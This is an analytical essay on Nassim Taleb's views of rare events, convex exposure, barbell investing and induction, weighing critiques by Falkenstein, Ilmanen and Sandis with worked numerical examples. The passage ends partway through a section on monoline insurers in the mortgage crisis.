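On Taleb's account, lenders made a similar mistake before the financial crisis of 2008. They valued the houses behind their loans at normal sale prices rather than at what the houses would fetch when borrowers were defaulting. After the mass foreclosures of 2007, most collateral fell to about a third of its expected value. Suppose a $100,000 loan has a 2 percent chance of default and is backed by a house that would normally sell for $90,000. The lenders' method gives an expected loss of 2 percent of $10,000, or $200. If the house brings only $30,000 after a default, the expected loss is 2 percent of $70,000, or $1,400, even though the probability of default is the same.

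### Convex and concave exposure

Whether large surprises help or hurt someone depends on the shape of the payoff function f. Suppose an investor pays $2 for a call option, which gives her the right to buy a share at $100. If the share ends at $100, the option is worthless and she loses $2. If the share is equally likely to end at $80 or $120, she either loses $2 or makes $18, an average gain of $8. The average share price is $100 in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the wider swings.

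Her exposure is convex, which means that the graph of f bends upward and the average of f(x) is at least as great as f of the average x. The person who sold her the option has a concave exposure, whose graph bends downward. He makes $2 if the price doesn't move and loses $8 on average if it swings. A bank that makes a loan also has a concave exposure, since it can earn at most the interest but can lose everything it lent.

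The buyer can lose at most $2, however badly she misjudges the share, while her potential gain has no limit. Taleb concludes that someone in her position has less need to understand x.

Greater uncertainty can make success both less likely and more valuable. Taleb shows this with the lognormal distribution, a skewed curve common in models of share prices. Suppose a project's average value stays at 100 while the spread of its possible values increases tenfold, from a standard deviation of 0.2 to one of 2 on a logarithmic scale. The chance that it ends up worth more than 100 falls from 46 to 16 percent, but the amount those good outcomes contribute to the average rises from 54 to 84. Taleb considers this typical of venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do. However, the calculation assumes that the average stays at 100, so it is not evidence that any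 particular risky project is worth that much.

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb applies convexity to investing with a plan he calls the barbell. He recommends putting 85 to 90 percent of one's money into the safest assets, such as Treasury bills, and the rest into extremely speculative bets. He avoids "medium risk" investments because he doesn't trust anyone's estimate of what medium risk is. The blog Slate Star Codex quotes the passage in *Book Review: The Black Swan*.

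For example, an investor with $100,000 might buy $90,000 of Treasury bills and make ten speculative bets of $1,000 each. If every bet fails, she still has $90,000 plus interest. If one returns fifty times its cost and the rest fail, she has $140,000 plus interest. She can know her worst result without estimating any probabilities, provided that the Treasury bills are safe.

She does need them to know whether the plan is any good. The $90,000 floor also holds for only one round. If all the bets fail every year and she restores the 90–10 split each time, she will have about 35 percent of her money left after ten years, ignoring interest.

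### The break-even probability

Suppose that someone sells a kind of insurance, collecting 1 every day and paying 500 on a day when disaster strikes. If p is the probability of disaster on any given day, his expected value per day is

1 − (500 × p)

This is zero when p is 0.002, or 0.2 percent. That is the break-even probability, the probability of disaster at which two options have the same expected value. Here the options are selling the insurance and staying out of the business. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, he makes half a unit a day on average. If it is 0.4 percent, he can expect to have 996 good days in every 1,000 and still lose money, because he collects 1,000 units and pays out 2,000.

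The Slate Star Codex review gives a more everyday example. In sunny California, a friend pays you $1 on every dry day and you pay him $1,000 on every rainy one. You will look clever for months, but you will lose money overall if it rains more than about one day in 1,001, or once in just under three years, and it rains more often than that even in California.

Someone who knows the break-even probability doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below break-even. In Taleb's trading example, the break-even chance of a fall is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, where ten times the chance of a fall equals the chance of a rise. He put the chance of a fall at 30 percent, so he would have been right to bet on a fall even if the true chance had been only a third of that. The insurance seller has much less room for error. He has to tell one disaster in 1,000 days from four, perhaps with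 only a short record that contains no disasters.

### What protection costs

Taleb recommends bets with small capped losses and a large possible gain, but this asymmetry alone doesn't show that a bet is good. The insurance seller's customer has it, since she pays 1 a day and collects 500 in a disaster, yet her break-even probability is the same as the seller's. She loses money on average if disasters are rarer than one day in 500. If the seller doubles his price, disasters have to be twice as common for her to break even. Likewise, the call option that gained $8 on average at a price of $2 gains nothing on average at a price of $10.

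The financial economist Eric Falkenstein makes this objection in *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* (2009). He argues that if people really underestimated extreme events, buying protection against them should make money on average. The usual protection against a crash is a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. If that price is below the current market price, the put is "out-of-the-money" and pays only after a fall. Falkenstein cites studies by Coval and Shumway and by Bondarenko in which selling such puts was unusually profitable, which means that buyers overpaid.

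He also doesn't accept that traders ignore fat tails. In May 2006, with General Motors shares at about $32, one-year options with strike prices near that level implied a yearly volatility of 60 percent. Options with a strike price of $15, which would pay off only if the shares collapsed, implied 140 percent, so traders were already charging substantially more for the risk of a collapse.

Falkenstein (2010), in *The Scope of the Empirical Failure*, collects results for other investments that offer a small chance of a large gain:

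| Investment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Call options furthest out of the money, one month from expiry, 1996–2005 | Loss of 37% in a month |
| Bets on horses at 100 to 1 | About 14 cents back per dollar |
| American lottery tickets | Loss of 47% |
| Most volatile stocks in the G7 countries, 1963–2003 | About 15% a year less than standard risk factors predict |

Bets on strong favorites at the racetrack, by contrast, returned about $1.03 per dollar. Three finance professors at Brigham Young University found a similar pattern in stocks that investors buy hoping for a huge payoff. These stocks returned 12 percent a year less than others of similar risk, according to the university's *Like buying a lottery ticket*.

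Falkenstein also thinks both ends of the barbell are poor investments. Investors in the safest assets give up the extra return on slightly longer or slightly riskier bonds, which he considers one of the few dependable rewards for risk. Investors at the speculative end have only Taleb's word that the average return is good. If nobody can quantify these bets, Taleb cannot know they are cheap. This objection is strong, and it follows from Taleb's own premise that nobody can compute the probabilities of very rare events.

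Taleb gave his fullest reply to another critic, the investment researcher Antti Ilmanen, whose survey of the evidence found that sellers of catastrophe insurance earn positive returns in the long run. In a comment on *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, Taleb (2013) objects that Ilmanen left out the 1987 stock market crash and the 2008 losses on bank loans. By his estimate, those loan losses wiped out every gain anyone had ever made from selling protection against rare events. He also rejects lotteries and racetracks as evidence because their payoffs are known or capped.

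Taleb's main argument concerns the size of the payoffs. He calculates that an option 12 standard deviations out of the money pays 5,000 times what it loses in value on a quiet day. At roughly 250 trading days a year, its buyer breaks even if a large enough move comes once in 20 years. For an option 20 standard deviations out, the multiple is 230,000, and the buyer breaks even if a large enough move comes once in about 900 years. He says we would need more than 2,000 years of data without a crash like that of 1987 before we could call selling such options safe.

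Sellers can also go bust even if no disaster happens. When traders become frightened, the price of distant options can rise a thousandfold or more, and a seller may have to buy them back or put up cash he doesn't have. Taleb says this is how the speculator Victor Niederhoffer was ruined, and that the options responsible expired worthless a few weeks later.

The reply succeeds for the most remote options, since no market has close to 900 years of relevant data, but the same lack of data also prevents anyone from showing that these options are cheap. The reply is weaker for the puts that investors commonly buy. Falkenstein notes that Bondarenko's study includes 1987 and still finds that buyers overpaid. Taleb agrees that options with a strike price near the current market price are too expensive, and says that he used to sell them.

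Psychology also can't settle whether protection against rare large losses is priced too low or too high. Taleb believes that people like frequent small gains and neglect the rare large loss, which would make protection cheap. Falkenstein (2013), in *A Happy Skewness Delusion*, holds that they like lottery tickets, which would make it expensive. Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor (2024), in *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions*, report that financial investors look for rare large gains, whereas people in many experiments who learn about their options by trying them out choose the opposite. A reader of Falkenstein's blog knew a man with both preferences, who regularly bought lottery tickets and also held corporate bonds for a little extra interest because he felt they would almost certainly not default.

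Even overpriced protection may be worth buying. Ilmanen replied to Taleb that he had never recommended selling insurance, and that Taleb had overlooked his survey's second conclusion, that sellers suffer sharp losses in bad times. Buyers are paid at those times, when they need the money most. A homeowner with a $300,000 house and a 0.2 percent yearly chance of losing it to fire has an expected loss of $600 a year. She may sensibly pay $1,000 a year for insurance, because she can spare the extra $400 but could not afford to replace the house.

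She would still like to pay less, and so would investors. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) compares puts with trend following, a strategy of moving to more defensive positions as losses persist. Trend following often works well in long declines, but no contract guarantees the payoff, and a sudden reversal can leave the investor in the wrong position. A put's payoff is guaranteed by contract, but its owner pays for that guarantee whether or not a crash comes.

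The homeowner's reasoning applies only to people who have something to protect. A put limits the losses of someone who owns stocks, but for someone who owns none it is a long-shot bet on a crash. The speculative end of a barbell also consists of long-shot bets, because the Treasury bills at the other end don't need insurance against a start-up's failure. Those bets have to be profitable on their own, and Falkenstein's figures give reason to doubt that they usually are.

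## What a record without disasters can show

Anyone who sells insurance against rare disasters has a record made up mostly of days without one. Taleb and Pilpel (2004), in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, worked out what such a record can establish. The paper is a draft that they never submitted to a journal and that still contains their notes to themselves. But it argues in detail that nobody can compute the probabilities of very rare events, a premise that *The Black Swan* mostly asserts.

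### The circle of data and distributions

A risk manager needs a probability distribution to estimate how likely a large loss is. She cannot observe the distribution directly, so she infers it from past results. But how many results she needs depends on the distribution. A few hundred may be plenty if it is Gaussian (a bell curve), but far too few if it is fat-tailed. So she can't tell whether she has enough results to infer the distribution unless she already knows what kind it is.

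Many people avoid this circularity by assuming a Gaussian distribution. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, its partners blamed a "ten sigma event", a move of ten standard deviations. If daily profits and losses are Gaussian, even an eight-sigma day should occur less than once in the history of the universe, according to *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011). Taleb and Pilpel find it more convincing that the partners used the wrong distribution.

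A Gaussian quantity exceeds its average by ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws. Student's t distribution with a tail exponent (α) of 2, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, exceeds that threshold about once in 200 draws if it has the same scale. Someone who had given this fat-tailed alternative only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand should, after a ten-sigma event, favor it over the Gaussian by more than 100 trillion to one.

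Safety margins fail for the same reason. A trader who can tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy might accept only bets that her model rates at one in a trillion. But that estimate depends on the distribution she assumed. Draws from a Gaussian exceed seven standard deviations roughly once in a trillion times, while draws from the fat-tailed alternative do so about once in 100.

### Four hidden generators

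Taleb and Pilpel imagine a person behind a veil who runs a program, which they call a generator, and shows us only the numbers it produces. They consider four kinds of generator.

| Generator | Example | What a sample reveals about the average |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A die | A good estimate, quickly |
| Gaussian | The bell curve | A good estimate, fairly quickly |
| Gaussian with rare jumps | Income from insuring against disasters | Nothing reliable before the first jump |
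| No finite moments | A power law with an α of 1 or less | Nothing, because there is no finite average |

Moments are the averages of a quantity and of its powers, from which statisticians calculate the mean and the variance.

After 1,000 throws of a fair die, the sample average is typically within about 0.05 of the true average, 3.5. Taleb and Pilpel contrast this with a freak die that has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on "1,000,000". Its true average is almost 1 higher, yet 999 out of 1,000 people who each threw it 1,000 times would never see the rare face. This die is bounded, since it never shows more than a million, even though Taleb and Pilpel conclude that a bounded generator cannot produce such surprises, so a bound is reassuring only if it is close to the values we have already seen.

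A Gaussian has no bound, but its extreme values become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the average. Of the values more than two standard deviations above the average, 94 percent are less than three above it.

The third generator usually draws from one Gaussian, which gives ordinary values, but occasionally jumps to another, which gives enormous ones. Before the first jump, every number comes from the ordinary Gaussian, so the data look exactly like those from the second generator. If a jump occurs once in 1,000 draws, it takes at least 1,000 draws to begin to see its effect on the average.

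The fourth generator's sample average never settles. Every sample still has a finite average, so a finite sample average cannot rule out an infinite true one, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out. For a power law with an α of 1 and a smallest value of 1, the largest of 1,000 draws is typically in the thousands, and the largest of a million is typically in the millions. A single draw can shift the average noticeably, however many we have. A generator that keeps changing unpredictably is different, though Taleb and Pilpel treat the two as equivalent. If someone secretly swaps one loaded die for another every day, the odds keep changing, but the average stays between 1 and 6.

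They also claim that data from the fourth generator look like data from the first two until a catastrophe occurs. That is true of the third generator but not the fourth. With an α of 1, one draw in 100 exceeds 100 times the smallest value, so the chance that 1,000 draws include none that large is about 1 in 23,000. A power law this extreme is easy to notice, but the paper's main result concerns rare jumps, which are much easier to miss.

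### A thousand clean days

If p is the daily probability of a disaster, A is the average result on ordinary days and D is the average result on disaster days, the overall average is

(1 − p) × A + p × D

A long clean record gives a good estimate of A. To decide what it shows about p and D, Taleb and Pilpel use an acceptance rule from the American philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi treated accepting a belief as a decision by someone who wants information but also wants to avoid error. His rule is to reject a hypothesis h if

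probability of h < q × M(h)

where M(h) measures how much information one gains by ruling h out. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how boldly one is willing to risk error. The rule explains why a low probability is not enough for rejection. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has one chance in a million of winning, but ruling it out also provides only a millionth of the information. The probability is therefore not below q times M, and the rule rejects no ticket. Otherwise we would conclude that no ticket will win.

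Now apply this to p. If each day carries the same independent chance of disaster, the probability of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Taleb and Pilpel treat all values of p as equally informative to rule out, and reject those for which this probability is below q. The values that survive satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ q

1 − p ≥ q^(1/n)

p ≤ 1 − q^(1/n)

With 1,000 clean days and q = 0.05, q^(1/n) is about 0.997, so the upper bound on p is about 0.003, or 0.3 percent a day. The insurance seller who collects 1 a day and pays out 500 after a disaster breaks even at 0.2 percent, so his clean record is compatible with anything from an average profit of nearly 1 a day to an average loss of about 0.5. The record is evidence against a disaster rate of 0.4 percent, which would give only a 2 percent chance of so many clean days. But at the break-even rate he would still have a 14 percent chance of such a record.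 He needs 1,497 clean days, about six years of trading, to bring the bound down to 0.2 percent.

With q = 0.05, this bound is the 95 percent confidence limit that statisticians commonly use. Levi's rule gives a different bound because it compares q × M with the probability of the hypothesis, whereas (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of the record if the hypothesis is true. Someone who starts with all values of p equally likely and applies the rule as Levi stated it gets a bound of about 1 percent, which leaves the seller even less certain.

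The seller can at least settle the matter by waiting, because his contract fixes the payment at 500. Taleb and Pilpel are concerned with people who don't know D. Such a person has never observed a disaster, so they allow her every possible probability distribution for D. Under some of these distributions she should conclude that D is small, under others that it is enormous, and under others she should draw no conclusion. Levi's second rule, for such ties, is to suspend judgment if that is one of the permissible options. Taleb and Pilpel therefore tell her to remain in "complete suspense" about D.

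She must then suspend judgment about the overall average too, because a large enough D can make it negative however small p is, as long as p is above zero. Suppose she collects 1 a day and p is 0.1 percent. If a disaster costs 500, she gains 0.5 a day on average. If it costs 5,000, she loses 4 a day, and if it costs 50,000, she loses 49. She could see 1,000 clean days in any of these cases. After a million clean days the bound on p falls to three in a million, but a disaster costing 10 million could still cost her 30 a day on average.

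The bound on p also depends on the assumption that the chance of disaster is the same every day. For a turkey that has been fed for 1,000 days, the bound puts the chance of slaughter on day 1,001 at no more than 0.3 percent. But the bound doesn't apply, because the farmer has already chosen the date of slaughter and so the chance isn't the same every day.

### Can a thin tail look fat?

A quiet record can thus hide rare jumps, and statistical tests can also miss power laws with moderately fat tails. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) reports how often eight tests detected that simulated data did not have exponential tails, which are thinner than those of any power law. With samples of 500 from a Student's t distribution, the tests succeeded only 23 to 48 percent of the time when α was 4, but every time when α was 1.

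Taleb told Sandis that the opposite mistake never happens, and his claim has some support. According to *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025), heavy-tailed families can fit lighter-tailed data reasonably well with a suitable exponent, but lighter-tailed distributions generally cannot model heavy-tailed data well.

But "never" is too strong. Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018), in *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails*, simulated 5,000 draws from a mixture of two Gaussians. About 95 percent came from one with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 1. Many values lay more than five standard deviations from the average, and the histogram looked heavy-tailed, although the mixture's tails are thin. They got a similar result from a mixture whose values all lie between -1 and 1. At least 6 of its 500 draws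 were more than five standard deviations from the average, compared with fewer than one in a million for a Gaussian.

A value many standard deviations from the mean can therefore refute a Gaussian model without showing that the distribution has fat tails. Klebanov and Volchenkova also prove that, for many distributions with infinite variance, such outliers become vanishingly rare in large samples because the extreme values also inflate the sample's standard deviation.

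Taleb could reply that their mixture of Gaussians has the same form as his third generator, which is dangerous however statisticians classify its tails. The wider Gaussian supplies only 5 percent of the draws but 85 percent of the variance, so anyone who becomes more careful after seeing an outlier has learned something true. This reply is fair, but it weakens the inference from an outlier, which shows that jumps occur but not that they follow a power law, under which ever larger jumps remain possible.

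Researchers have mistaken other distributions for power laws. For nearly two decades, they said that the distances people travel follow one. Ferres and Gonçalves (2026), in *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, tested this on 2.1 billion movements by 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile, recorded before and during the lockdowns of 2020. They found that trips within a neighborhood are roughly lognormal, and that pooling trips on different scales produces what looks like a power law. The resemblance disappears in samples of more than 10,000 trips. With two million trips, their test rejected a power law for 97 to 98 percent of the distances at which they tried starting the tail.

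They also compared samples of equal size, to check that pooled data did not resemble a power law merely because the pooled samples were larger. The tails of individual users' data failed the test 53 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for pooled samples. The longest trips followed a few routes between cities. In a sample of two million trips under full lockdown, the hundred longest had only seven different lengths.

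A lognormal has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, so this mistake was about how heavy the tail is, not about whether it is Gaussian. In the simulations in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a statistical comparison sometimes classified power-law samples as lognormal and lognormal samples as power laws. These errors became less common as samples grew, and fell to a few per thousand when "undecided" was an allowed answer. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) reports that another method also misclassified some lognormal samples as power laws.

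The two mistakes still differ in how people discover them. Ferres and Gonçalves corrected an apparent power law by collecting more ordinary data. Someone who takes the third generator for a Gaussian can collect ordinary data for years and discover the mistake only when they go bankrupt.

### A hypothesis that no quiet record refutes

In *Nassim Taleb*, Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker that an outlier can always surprise someone with a thin-tailed model, but with a fat-tailed model "nothing can surprise you", because quiet periods and large deviations both fit it. He therefore assumes fat tails unless he has good reason to rule them out.

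A follower of Popper would find this suspicious, since Popper required scientific theories to be refutable. He complained that psychoanalysis could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dives in to save one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a statement that no failed search can show to be false, and the claim that a market will someday make an enormous jump is similar. The turkey's theory is more scientific by this standard, since a single day can refute it. Taleb presents his asymmetry as related to Popper's, but he wants people to adopt the hypothesis that is hard to test.

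The objection applies only to the vague claim that jumps of some size happen at some rate, and more specific claims can be tested. If someone says that jumps occur on 1 percent of days, 1,000 days without a jump are strong evidence against it, because the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 23,000 if the claim were true. Ferres and Gonçalves likewise tested and rejected a particular power law. But Popper's rules of method forbid defenders from rescuing the hypothesis by lowering the supposed rate after every quiet year.

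Someone who assigns probabilities to hypotheses, as Popper did not, can also treat each quiet day as a little evidence against jumps. A long quiet record is then good evidence against frequent jumps but almost none against very rare ones. Suppose she starts with even odds between no jumps at all and jumps on 0.2 percent of days. After 1,000 days without a jump, the probability of the jump hypothesis falls from 50 percent to 12 percent. If the hypothesis is jumps on 0.01 percent of days, its probability falls only to 47.5 percent.

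Taleb can also answer that assuming fat tails is a precaution, which need not be a testable theory. But he then needs a way to rule fat tails out in some cases, or people would have to treat every loaf of bread as a possible catastrophe. Past data alone cannot do this. Taleb and Pilpel observe that a million coin tosses do not rule out the coin exploding like a nuclear bomb on the next toss. We rule it out because we know some physics. Similarly, Taleb told Walker that Australia may have someone 2.4 meters tall, but biology rules out anyone 5 kilometers tall, whereas he knows of no such limit on prices.

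Background knowledge also limits the main result of the 2004 paper. Its "complete suspense" about D depends on Taleb and Pilpel's assumption that past outcomes are the only information anyone has about the generator's parameters. The insurance seller can also get information about them from his contract.

Sometimes the limit exists but is too high to help much. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) notes that no disease can kill more people than are alive, which was 7.7 billion in 2020. If 1,000 years without a catastrophic pandemic let us put its probability at no more than 0.3 percent a year, the expected toll could still be as high as 23 million deaths a year.

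A known maximum does not determine the average either. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a method for calculating the average of a quantity that has a very distant upper bound. They transform the quantity into one with no bound, estimate its tail, and then reverse the transformation. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) objects that there are infinitely many other ways to cut off the tail, each giving a different average.

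For example, suppose epidemics killing at least 1,000 people follow a power law with an α of 0.5. If we count every epidemic that would exceed 7.7 billion deaths as killing exactly 7.7 billion, the average is about 5.5 million deaths. If we exclude those epidemics as impossible and rescale the remaining probabilities, the average is about 2.8 million.

Bayesian statisticians would bound the tail another way, by replacing Taleb and Pilpel's set of all possible distributions for D with a single prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the record. Suppose a trader thinks a disaster is equally likely to cost 100, 1,000 or 10,000, an average of 3,700. If she also starts with all values of p equally likely, 1,000 clean days give her an average estimate for p of about 0.1 percent. Her expected loss is then about 3.7 a day, so she should charge more than that for a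 day's insurance.

Suppose a colleague agrees with her, except that he sees a 1 percent chance that a disaster would cost 10 million. His expected loss is more than 100 a day. If they both think the size of a disaster is unrelated to its frequency, further clean days will lower both estimates of p but will not change either trader's opinion about D. To settle their disagreement they need other evidence, such as what similar disasters have cost elsewhere or what physically limits the damage.

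## Whether knowing the consequences also depends on induction

Observing more days without a disaster will not settle a disagreement between two traders about how much one would cost. Yet in a passage of *The Black Swan* that Value Investing World (2012) reproduces, Taleb recommends focusing on "the consequences (which you can know) rather than the probability (which you can't know)". If people know the consequences only by inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, his advice depends on the inference that Hume questioned.

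The word "consequences" can mean three things. Suppose a woman owns a house beside a river. She may want to know how high the water could rise, which is the size of the event. She may want to know what three meters of water would do to her house, which is the effect of an event of a given size. Or she may want to know the most she could lose. If her insurance policy covers everything above $1,000, her loss is limited to $1,000, and she can know this without knowing the size or the effect of any flood.

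### The size of the event

Taleb's claim does not hold for the size of disasters. His own work with Pilpel shows that a record free of disasters puts a bound on how often they happen but not on how large they are.

Knowing exactly how an event's effect depends on its size is not enough without knowing the size. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a firm that correctly bet in 2017 that markets would be calmer than other traders expected, but still went bust. Taleb illustrates this with a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's market move in standard deviations. In one seven-day week, the market moves by 1 on five days and by 0 on two, and the holder gains 2. In another, it doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5, and the holder loses 18. The average move is about 0.71 in both weeks. Anyone who reads the contract can calculate that the holder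 loses 24 on a move of 5, but can't tell from it whether such a move will come. Morgan Stanley's bet on a mild fall in property prices went wrong in a similar way, losing $10 billion according to CAIA, an association of investment analysts.

There are some events that nobody has thought of. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, give the example of a gambler who knows only European roulette, which has a single zero, and sits down at an American wheel, which also has a double zero. The double zero has never occurred to her, even as an improbable outcome, so she cannot work out what it would do to her bets. Faulkner and colleagues interpret Taleb's Black Swans as events that a person either never imagined or wrongly ruled out. On this reading, nobody can work out the consequences of a Black Swan in advance by thinking about that particular event.

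### The effect of an event of a given size

Taleb has a better case when he talks about effects. In *Why We Don't Know What We Talk About* (2012), he writes that the limits of our knowledge apply to x but not necessarily to f(x). In one of his examples, x is arsenic, coffee or aspirin and f(x) is how your body responds to it.

But the claim that arsenic poisons people is a causal generalization, like Hume's examples of bread that nourishes and water that suffocates. People learned it from past cases, and each new dose is a case that nobody has observed. Knowing f therefore requires the kind of inference for which Hume could find no foundation.

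Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, try to learn about f from as little evidence as possible. Their test for fragility uses only an object's response to stress, not probabilities. A porcelain cup suffers less from a hundred small knocks than from one knock a hundred times as hard. When harm grows faster than the stress, the exposure is concave and large surprises are especially dangerous. The test looks for this acceleration, and they argue that it works even with a poor model, just as an inaccurate ruler can show that a child is growing even though it gives the wrong height.

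For example, suppose a bank calculates that it would lose $1 million if house prices fell by 5 percent, $3 million if they fell by 10 percent and $9 million if they fell by 15 percent. Even without knowing how likely any of these falls is, the bank can see that its losses accelerate.

Taleb and Douady also argue that for anything that has survived for long, damage must grow faster than the size of the shock. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If the damage from an earthquake were proportional to its strength, the small ones would have destroyed our buildings long ago.

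This is a good argument, but it relies on experience, because it infers how buildings respond to shocks from the fact that they are still standing. The test also has to extrapolate from stresses already tried or modeled to larger ones. A cup that survives falls of one, two and three centimeters shows no harm, and so no acceleration of harm. Its owner knows from other broken cups that a fall of one meter would probably break it. Financial positions can be harder to judge, because the shape of their payoffs often changes. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022), a later paper on the same method, notes that most payoffs in finance are convex only within a certain range and become linear or concave beyond it. Someone who tests a position only within the convex range would conclude that large moves help her.

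The effect of an event can also depend on how likely people thought it was. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb remarks that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have done less damage if people had expected it, because fewer would have lived on the coast and they would have had a warning system. The same wave would then have had a different effect, f.

### The limit on a loss

A limit on losses can protect someone against events of any size, including ones she has never imagined. The gambler who stakes $10 on red cannot lose more than $10, even if the ball lands on a double zero that she didn't know was there. Taleb and Pilpel need such a limit because they advise people to suspend judgment about the size of a disaster, but also to wait for the black swan and make sure that it doesn't destroy them. People who have suspended judgment can't follow this advice by working out how bad the disaster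 will be. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes the same point mathematically: if the payoff function f levels off at both ends, the payoff can be thin-tailed even when x is fat-tailed.

A limit on losses still depends on the world behaving as it has before. The homeowner's policy caps her loss only if the insurer has the money and a court would make it pay. A sea wall keeps out waves lower than its top as long as the concrete is as strong as the samples engineers tested. A firewall contains a fire if the builders left no gaps and the materials resist heat as they did in the laboratory.

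Governments can also remove a limit on losses. Before 1998, foreign investors in Russian government bonds could protect themselves against a fall in the ruble with forward contracts, which fix the rate for a later exchange of currencies. On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended many payments to foreigners for 90 days, including payments on forward contracts. The ruble fell by more than 60 percent in the last two weeks of the month. An investor who had foreseen the fall and bought protection therefore held a contract that became valuable just as the other side stopped paying. In December, the IMF reported that investors had come to see even hedged positions as vulnerable.

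A small stake limits losses more dependably than a large stake with a guarantee, because it depends on fewer assumptions. Suppose an investor owns a share worth $100 and pays $2 for an option to sell it at $90. The most she can lose is $12, if the seller of the option pays. If the share falls to $40 and the seller is bankrupt, she loses $62. A second investor puts $12 into shares and keeps $88 in cash. He can't lose more than $12 either, and he doesn't need anyone to pay him, although he still needs the cash to keep its value. He also gives up most of the gain if the share rises.

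### Sandis's challenge

Sandis raised the general objection in an interview with Taleb, saying that logic allows any domain to switch instantly from Mediocristan to Extremistan, or back. Next year's book market, for example, might have no bestsellers. Taleb's advice about which situations to seek and avoid ignores this possibility, and Sandis thought Taleb was right to ignore it. But Taleb can do so only by relying on facts about the past, so Sandis suggested that Taleb's scepticism is itself "grounded on inference based on past irregularities".

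On this view, the turkey and the investor who learns from its mistake reason in the same way. The turkey expects more meals because it has had many meals, and the investor expects more crashes because there have been crashes before. The investor differs only in having chosen better evidence. Sandis thought that justified belief does not require logical certainty, and he suspected that Taleb agreed, so he did not mean the comparison as a refutation.

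Taleb answered by siding with the practical scepticism of Sextus Empiricus, who read a scar as a sign of a wound. Such "commemorative signs" remind people of something they have seen together with the sign before, so reading them is very close to following what Hume called custom. Taleb thus concedes that he relies on induction in ordinary cases. Later in the interview he said that his table does not jump three feet to the left, because the random behavior of its particles is predictable in the aggregate. He evidently takes no precautions against the table jumping.

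Taleb also answered with his asymmetry, adding that after an extreme event "we know we're in Extremistan" and can avoid its traps. Sandis's point still applies. A crash proves only that the market was able to crash. To avoid the next one, an investor has to assume that the market still can, but Sandis's switch could also have removed that possibility. Taleb could reply that someone who wrongly prepares for a crash loses only the cost of the preparation, while someone who wrongly fails to prepare may lose everything. That is a good reason to prepare, but it assumes that we know what each mistake would cost.

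Sandis ended by asking whether Taleb is concerned with impact only in relation to probability after all, a question Taleb did not answer directly. To some extent he has to be. The exploding coin that Taleb and Pilpel describe would be worse than any market crash, but nobody takes precautions against it because it is so improbable.

### Relying on better-supported generalizations

Taleb does not need to avoid induction to defend his advice. He can argue that people always have to rely on some generalizations, and that his advice lets them rely on better ones. The woman by the river could rely on the generalization that the water never rises above three meters. She might have 50 years of records for it, but a single flood could refute it and destroy her house. If she moves to the top of a hill, she relies instead on the generalization that water runs downhill. Both rest on induction, but the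 second has far more evidence behind it, from many more places, and physicists can explain why it holds.

Generalizations about one's own position are also easier to check. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks, but nobody can run an experiment to learn how often world wars happen. The homeowner can read her policy and look at the insurer's accounts before a flood, and change insurers if she finds a problem, whereas the turkey had no way to discover its mistake in time.

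She can also combine several limits, so that she doesn't depend on any one of them. Suppose she has insurance, savings in a bank and a brother who would take her in, and each of these has a 1 in 20 chance of failing her when she needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance of something that would defeat all three at once, such as a war. Even if each limit still has an overall failure rate of 1 in 20, the chance that all three fail is now about 1 in 100. A fourth limit with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

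Nearly all of that 1 in 100 comes from the probability of a war, and according to Taleb, nobody can compute the probability of rare events like that. To tell how safe she is, the homeowner therefore has to know how her limits work and whether the disaster she fears would also strike the people and things that protect her. Counting the limits, or looking up how often each has failed in ordinary times, isn't enough.

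An episode in Malaysia shows how much this can matter. In September 1998 the government imposed foreign exchange controls that forced banks to close out their currency swaps, contracts to exchange one currency for another and later reverse the exchange. Market participants told the IMF that those who had contracted with institutions inside Malaysia lost the most. Those who had contracted with institutions outside the country, beyond the government's reach, lost less on the same currency because international banks agreed to settle at the rates quoted just before the controls. International banks then began to separate domestic from offshore exposure elsewhere in Asia and to reduce their domestic exposure.

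### A guarantee that failed with the mortgages

In the American mortgage crisis, banks lost money on guarantees that depended on the same event as the things they covered. *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a study by the derivatives trade association ISDA, examines the losses of 12 large banks that had bought protection from "monoline" insurers, so called because they traditionally had only one line of business, insuring municipal bonds. For years nearly all of these insurers had the highest possible credit rating.

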